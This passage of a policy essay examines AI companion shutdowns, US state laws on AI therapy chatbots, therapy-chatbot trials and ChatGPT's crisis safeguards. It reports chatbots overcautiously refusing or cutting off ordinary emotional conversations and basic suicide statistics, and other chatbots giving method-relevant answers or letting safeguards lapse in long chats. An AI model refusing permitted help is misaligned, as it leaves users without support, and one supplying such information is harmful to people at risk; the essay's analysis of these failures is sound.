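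Hiding a companion could delay help because friends can't ask about a relationship they don't know about. Interviews in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* suggest that users who expect disapproval reach out to people less. But someone who fears judgement may not have confided in anyone to begin with. A participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) was less guarded with a chatbot than with a therapist. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which studied people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems, distinguishes fear of other people's judgement from users' own shame. Either could keep someone from seeking care, but no study appears to have compared how long secretive and open users wait before seeking it.

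Losing a companion is harder for users who have kept it secret. The Chinese article describes a restaurant owner in Shandong who had told nobody about her AI partner. After he vanished, she read their old messages at night until she fell asleep. Online groups may help people in her position, since *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) finds that contact with other users eases the stigma they face offline. But a platform that shuts down a companion may shut down its forum too.

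### Gentler ways to withdraw a companion

*Notice* is the simplest measure. In an experiment by Gahui Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people who knew that an immersive AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than people for whom it ended suddenly, and the warning helped the most attached people most. Do and colleagues' own data give weaker support. They found no clear immediate difference between changes that companies had explained in advance and changes that they hadn't, although expressions of depression grew faster over the next two weeks after the changes without advance explanation. With only 19 changes to compare, they could easily have missed a real effect.

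*After the lights go out*, a study of Chinese social media posts about a shutdown, points out that notice also gives people time to save conversations and plan a move. But notice doesn't prevent grief. The companion app Soulmate gave its users about a week's warning before it closed in 2023, and many of the 58 people the researcher Jaime Banks surveyed still described the loss as a death. Many also tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

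*Exporting conversations* makes such a move easier. There is little reason to stop users from taking their companion elsewhere when a company is retiring an old model, but when a regulator is trying to end a harmful dependence, an export tool may just move it to an app with fewer safeguards. A readable archive that users can keep but can't easily load into another chatbot might be a reasonable compromise, though a determined user could get around this. Companies offered any practical help, including exports, refunds or a farewell, in only eight of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues collected.

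Letting users return to the old version has better experimental support. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion users to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Their expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if the company let them go back. Among users who imagined an unchanged companion, the same offer raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. So companies should probably make the offer only to people whose companion has changed. The experiment measured what people expected to feel, and they may be wrong about that.

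Losing a companion may be harder for users who think they might get it back. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found in forum posts that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to repair their companion, while those who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure. People who choose to leave may, however, be readier to do so. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after a day of protest, which may have given its admirers reason to hope that the next retirement would be temporary too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend explaining plainly whether a change is permanent, and winding a companion down gradually in a "sunset mode". Nobody seems to have tested whether a gradual ending hurts less than a sudden one.

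Replika eventually restored the feature for existing users but not for new ones. In the example at the start, this would gain 0.5 a year for every new user kept away, without imposing the initial loss of 3 on anyone. It resembles applying stricter painkiller rules to new patients first. It is the wrong choice when a companion is seriously harming its existing users, and a company would still have to look for minors and people in danger among them. But when the harm is moderate and nobody has measured it well yet, this approach prevents new attachments while leaving time to find out whether the existing ones are doing people any good.

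## Limits on mental-health support from chatbots

Many people who don't think of a chatbot as a companion still tell one about their panic attacks, their divorce or their wish to die. Several American states forbid companies from offering a chatbot as a therapist, which removes a small number of specialised products. AI companies also make general assistants such as ChatGPT decline some emotional conversations or refer the user to a crisis line. These limits can affect any user, including someone who only wants to complain about their boss.

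### Illinois bans the AI therapist

The best-known ban is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025. It bans anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

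The act also restricts how professionals use AI. A psychologist may use it for billing, scheduling and keeping notes, but she may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or "detect emotions or mental states". If she used software that listened to a session and warned her that a client sounded suicidal, she would apparently be breaking the law, even if the client had asked her to use it.

According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), Illinois's ban on AI therapy is meant to protect patients from unqualified AI products and to protect the jobs of the state's mental-health workers. The aim of protecting jobs is a reason for some caution about the aim of protecting patients, since a rule can protect jobs without making any patient safer.

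The Illinois act defines therapy as a service provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. Read literally, this might cover ChatGPT consoling a widower, but OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as therapy. The act most clearly affects companies that describe their products as therapy, such as Ash, which blocked users in Illinois. So a clinic there can't let its patients talk to a chatbot under a psychologist's supervision, although anyone can confide in a general assistant without supervision.

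Suppose 100 people lose a therapy app, 40 stop using chatbots for support and 60 move to a general assistant. By the net-gain formula, total harm rises if the assistant is more than 1.67 times as harmful as the app (1 + 40/60). Nobody has measured how many users would move or how harmful the assistant is relative to the app. The assistant could well be safer, because its maker can afford a safety team. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, described a small app whose users treated its panda as a therapist, although the app was not designed for suicide prevention. The company, Earkick, adopted the language of therapy after its users did and later dropped it, so a ban on such language may change little besides the marketing.

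Other states have followed, though lists differ on how many. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide on an app maker's website, counted six states with laws aimed at AI therapy in October 2026, including Utah, which permits it. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine. Rhode Island's law copies Illinois's almost word for word. Nevada bars companies from implying that a chatbot is a therapist, and from offering one "specifically programmed" to do a therapist's work. Tennessee only forbids advertising AI as a qualified mental-health professional. California nearly joined them with SB 903, which would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*). Moen reports that the state's AI-therapy bill, apparently this one, was vetoed.

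Tennessee's rule is much easier to defend than Illinois's. A person who believes that a chatbot is licensed may stop looking for a licensed therapist. Banning the false claim deprives users of almost nothing of value, so preventing even a small harm justifies the rule. Removing the product itself needs better evidence, because it may be helping some of its users.

### Disclosure and privacy in Utah

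The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) requires a mental-health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before anyone uses it, again when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. The company behind the chatbot may not sell what users type, and can share their health information only in a few cases, such as when a doctor requests it with the user's consent. The chatbot may show labelled advertisements, but the company can't use what a user has said to choose them, for example by advertising sleeping pills to someone who mentions insomnia. Fines go up to $2,500 per violation.

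The law also gives companies a reason to work on safety. If the state accuses a company of practising without a licence, the company can defend itself by showing that it filed a written safety policy and followed it. The policy must require that licensed therapists help develop the chatbot, explain how the company responds to acute danger, and describe tests to ensure that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist. Few companies could show this today because hardly anyone has compared the two. The rule encourages companies to produce that evidence, whereas a ban can prevent anyone from gathering it, as happened with MDMA.

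These duties take away very little of the chatbots' benefit, and they address a real danger, because people tell therapy chatbots things that an advertiser or an employer could use against them. But they don't improve the advice. The safety policy is voluntary, so a company can keep users' conversations confidential and comply with the rest of the law even if its chatbot gives terrible advice.

Utah's definition may also be broader than Illinois's ban. It covers a chatbot that conducts therapy-like conversations if "a reasonable person would believe" it can help with a mental-health condition, whatever the company advertises. That could include ChatGPT, since many reasonable people believe it can help.

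### What the therapy trials found

In March 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that composes its replies instead of choosing them from a script. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) called it the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

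| Average fall in symptom score | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Eating-disorder concerns | 9.8 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

Each condition has its own scale, so the rows can't be compared with one another. Depression is scored out of 27, and a difference of about 3.5 points would matter to most patients. But that difference is much smaller than the headline fall of up to 51% in depression symptoms, which Landes repeats in *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*. By eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much as people with Therabot.

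As in the trial of therapy for gaming addiction, the waiting list was an easy comparison to beat. But nearly three quarters of the people with Therabot were receiving no other treatment, according to The Brighter Side of News' *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care*. If a law took the chatbot away, people like them would be in roughly the same position as those on the waiting list, so the trial may estimate the lost benefit better than a comparison with a therapist would.

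The safety results are harder to apply elsewhere. A person monitored every conversation and could intervene, according to the Associated Press report excerpted in Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up*. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial also excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, argues in Geisel School of Medicine's *Regulators Struggle to Keep Up* that the field needs to be much more cautious.

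In a 2025 study, Liana Spytska randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukraine's war zones either to daily use of a chatbot called Friend or to three hours a week with a therapist. After eight weeks, anxiety had fallen by 30% to 35% in the chatbot group and by 45% to 50% in the therapist group. The chatbot group improved about two thirds as much, even though the other group received more therapy than most people can get. The study had no untreated group, however, so it is unclear how much of either improvement would have happened anyway. Also in 2025, Thomas Hull and colleagues followed 305 users of the chatbot Ash for ten weeks and reported less depression and anxiety, but their study had no comparison group.

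Timothy Campellone and colleagues gave 160 adults either a scripted or a generative version of another therapy chatbot for two weeks and recorded no serious harm from either. This is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to reliably detect rare ones. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 92% chance of finding no such case among 80 users.

None of these studies tested a general assistant used as a therapist. The Dartmouth researchers warn in *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) that companies have not trained existing companion chatbots to treat clinical symptoms or evaluated them for that use. ChatGPT may be better than Therabot at conversation but worse at challenging users at the right time. OpenAI replaces its models so often that a model might be unavailable by the time a trial of it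 is published. A trial could still compare ways of responding that outlast any one model, such as continuing to talk or redirecting the user.

### Why Woebot closed

Woebot, an app launched in 2017, guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to question the thoughts that distress them. It mostly followed human-written scripts. In an early trial, its founder Alison Darcy and two colleagues gave 70 students either Woebot or an e-book about depression for two weeks, and depression fell significantly only in the Woebot group. By 2021 the company had won a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA for a treatment for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

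The company shut the app on 30 June 2025. Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, as Aguilar (2025) reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*. Adding generative AI would have made them even harder to meet, because the agency had issued no guidance on how to test such products. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something that would not need the FDA's permission.

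No regulator ordered Woebot to close. Its apps had run for years as wellness tools, and the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* notes that the FDA had never evaluated them. FDA authorisation presumably mattered because the company wanted to sell a treatment that doctors would prescribe and insurers would pay for. Founders also have an interest in blaming regulators when a business fails. By 2025 people could have far more natural conversations with ChatGPT, and Woebot might have struggled even if the FDA had moved faster.

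Still, the incentives are perverse, because a company that claims its chatbot treats depression has to prove it at great expense, while a company whose assistant happens to talk to depressed people does not. Dropping the proof requirement would be a mistake, since patients need some way to tell a treatment from a gimmick. But the FDA could make honest claims cheaper to prove by specifying what evidence it wants. Otherwise people will tend to end up with untested products that make no medical claims. *Woebot (2017–2025)*, a blog post written as an obituary, puts the app's users at about 1.5 million, and nobody seems to have found out what they used afterward.

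*The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that another founder, Joe Braidwood, launched an AI therapy service called Yara in 2024 and later withdrew it because he thought it was dangerous for people with serious problems. He wrote that AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous" when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down* (2025). His judgement deserves to be taken seriously because he gave up his own company over it, but it doesn't show how often vulnerable users came to harm or whether they did better after Yara closed.

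### What people without a therapist use

About half of American adults with a mental illness get no treatment in a given year. Darcy told CBS News that stigma, insurance and cost keep people from getting treatment. In a 2022 survey by the American Psychological Association, 60% of psychologists had no room for new patients. The Illinois act is meant to ensure that qualified people deliver therapy, but it has no provision for training or paying them.

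Some people who go without mental-health care already use general chatbots. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in 2025 and found that 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those who had, 93% thought it helped, though that doesn't show the advice was good. Leah Ajmani and colleagues collected accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental-health crisis, often because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening their friends.

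For these people, the alternatives to a chatbot are an internet forum, a self-help book, alcohol, or nothing. Comparing it with a good therapist therefore understates its value, though a comparison with nothing would overstate it if a friend would have answered the phone. A regulator would need to know which alternative is usual, but no survey appears to have covered what people in Illinois did after losing a therapy app.

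### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first large-scale estimates of how often people in serious distress use a general assistant.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

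The categories overlap, and the message figure (0.05%) includes vaguer signs of suicidal thoughts than the user figure (0.15%). For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people.

These figures, like the deaths among Character.AI's users, don't show how many people the chatbot has harmed. In a US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with a huge number of users will have many who are planning suicide. The 0.15% could even rise if ChatGPT improved and more people felt able to confide in it.

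The estimates are uncertain too. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably, and that its detection system produces some false alarms. The company doesn't explain in the post how far it corrected for these.

Researchers would need a comparison to find the harm. OpenAI could randomly vary ChatGPT's replies to signs of distress, using only replies that clinicians consider acceptable, and ask consenting users a few weeks later how they are doing.

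### When chatbots have failed people in crisis

There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond badly, though nobody knows how often this changes what happens to the user. They can be too permissive or too restrictive, sometimes on the same subject. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots messages that hinted at suicidal intent or contained delusions. In one message, a person who had just lost their job asked about tall bridges, and some chatbots, including one sold for therapy, supplied the information. In another 2025 study, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude reliably handled the safest and most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on those in between. Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics about suicide.

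Long conversations are a particular problem. In August 2025, as the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his death, the company published *Helping people when they need it most*. It acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly offer a helpline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violated its safeguards. It also admitted that OpenAI's classifier, the software that judges how dangerous a message is, sometimes underestimated the danger and let through content it should have blocked.

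These failures justify changes to the product, but they don't by themselves justify refusing to talk about suicide. A chatbot can withhold information about methods and still let someone talk about their suicidal thoughts.

### The tightening of ChatGPT

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it thought followed safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also updated the default model on 3 October, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) records.

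Eleven days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental-health concerns, and that many users without such problems had found it "less useful/enjoyable" as a result. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him adding that the company had now mitigated the serious problems and could relax the rules in most cases. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) reports that users had complained that the chatbot had become less expressive.

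Companies rarely acknowledge so plainly the benefits lost to a restriction. Altman did not quantify the loss, and he had a commercial reason to loosen the rules. But his company had accepted the loss while it worked on something better, which is how a temporary precaution is supposed to work.

OpenAI's evidence that it had found something better comes mainly from its own tests. In tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians judged that it gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The company also estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% rarer in real use. The post doesn't include the starting rate, so this could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

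The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were desirable. Some disagreement is normal in psychiatry, but it makes the standard for a good reply uncertain. None of the tests measured whether users felt better or were safer a month later.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not in danger, because so few users are. In a group of 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk, a detector that catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not. These accuracy figures are invented, but they aren't pessimistic.

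| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the flags are correct. The other 88% might include flags on a novelist writing a death scene, a nurse asking about overdoses or a teenager quoting a song.

A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer people, but it would usually miss more who are at risk. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of those not at risk and caught 60% of those who were, it would find 900 people at risk, flag about 1,000 others and miss 600. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens after a flag. The following comparison of three responses uses the first detector and assumes that an appropriate response is worth 1 to a person at risk.

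| Response | Benefit to each person at risk | Cost to each person wrongly flagged | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask gently how they are | 1 | 0.02 | about +1,150 |
| Break off to give a helpline message | 1 | 0.1 | about +350 |
| End the conversation | 1 | 0.5 | about -3,640 |

The detector is equally inaccurate in each row, and only the harm from a mistake changes. A nurse who gets an unnecessary question can reply that she is at work and carry on. If the chatbot ends the conversation, she doesn't get her answer and may learn not to ask again. Ending conversations would do as much good as harm only if it helped each person at risk by 3.7 instead of 1.

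The case for ending these conversations depends on whether doing so saves lives. If it saved even one of the 1,350 people, most of us would accept the other 9,985 interruptions. But someone who has finally mentioned suicide and finds the conversation closed may call a helpline, or may conclude that nobody wants to hear about it. If the second reaction is common, ending the chat is harmful even if the detector makes no mistakes.

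Asking questions carries less risk. Doctors used to worry that asking about suicide might plant the idea, but a 2014 review of 13 studies found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked. OpenAI's published examples mostly show the chatbot asking gentle questions. In one, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. The chatbot replies that they deserve connection with others too, then asks why talking to it feels easier.

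### Being sent to a hotline

A crisis line can put a frightened person in touch with another human within minutes, which a chatbot can't do. By Moen's count, twelve laws in eleven American states now require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A referral is also the easiest thing for a company to cite in its defense when a family sues.

Users don't always find it helpful when a chatbot redirects them. Steven Siddals and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. The participants valued having somewhere safe to talk, but some felt rejected when the chatbots' safety rules interrupted them at their most vulnerable moments. In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers complained that they were switched to a stricter model without warning when they sent emotional messages. These accounts show that redirection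 sometimes hurts, but not how often, because people saved by a helpline may have no reason to write about the chatbot that suggested it.

The wording of a referral can affect whether people use crisis services. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support service, with users whose posts suggested a crisis. Some received ordinary information about crisis services. Others were first asked what might stop them from contacting one, and got a reply that addressed that worry. The second group was 23% more likely to report later that they had used a crisis service. Many users never answered the follow-up question, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the change cost almost nothing and kept people talking a little longer.

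A chatbot can also give the number of a crisis line and then continue the conversation. Users keep the support they came for, and those who aren't suicidal lose only a few seconds. The main danger is that someone keeps talking to the chatbot all night instead of calling, and neither the trials nor the interviews show how often that happens.

### Changes in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults who use ChatGPT name a friend or relative as a trusted contact, who has to accept (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message without any of the chat.

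Human review greatly reduces false alarms. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the mistaken flags in the example and upheld 90% of the correct ones, messages would be sent about 1,215 people at risk and 499 others, so 71% of the messages would be justified instead of 12%. But strangers would have read parts of 11,335 people's private conversations. Users choose whether to enrol, so they can decide whether the loss of privacy is worth it. However, the people who most need help may be the least likely to have someone they can name as a contact.

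The following week, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described "safety summaries", brief notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In difficult tests where the danger emerged over several suicide or self-harm conversations, safe responses improved by 39%. Users showed no clear preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. If these results hold up, better detection has reduced the risk without the loss Altman described, which a blanket rule could not do. New York's limits on chatbots' memory for minors might require companies to turn such a feature off for the young people it could help most.

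Safeguards still fail. In October 2026, Common Sense Media reported that protections in ChatGPT's version for teenagers weren't working as OpenAI had promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). ChatGPT can fail in this way and still draw complaints that it is too cautious, because one detector can make both kinds of error. In the example, the same detector missed 150 people and wrongly flagged almost 10,000.

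Later that month, OpenAI adopted a much harsher response to a different danger. ChatGPT can now end conversations in which someone appears fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily suspend the accounts of people who have several such conversations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). The threat to other people makes the case for ending a conversation stronger, and doing so may sometimes be right. But some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have violent thoughts that horrify them and that they don't want to act on. They often need to describe these thoughts to get help, and many are too ashamed to tell anyone they know. A detector could easily mistake them for a threat, and suspending their accounts would seem to confirm their fears about themselves.
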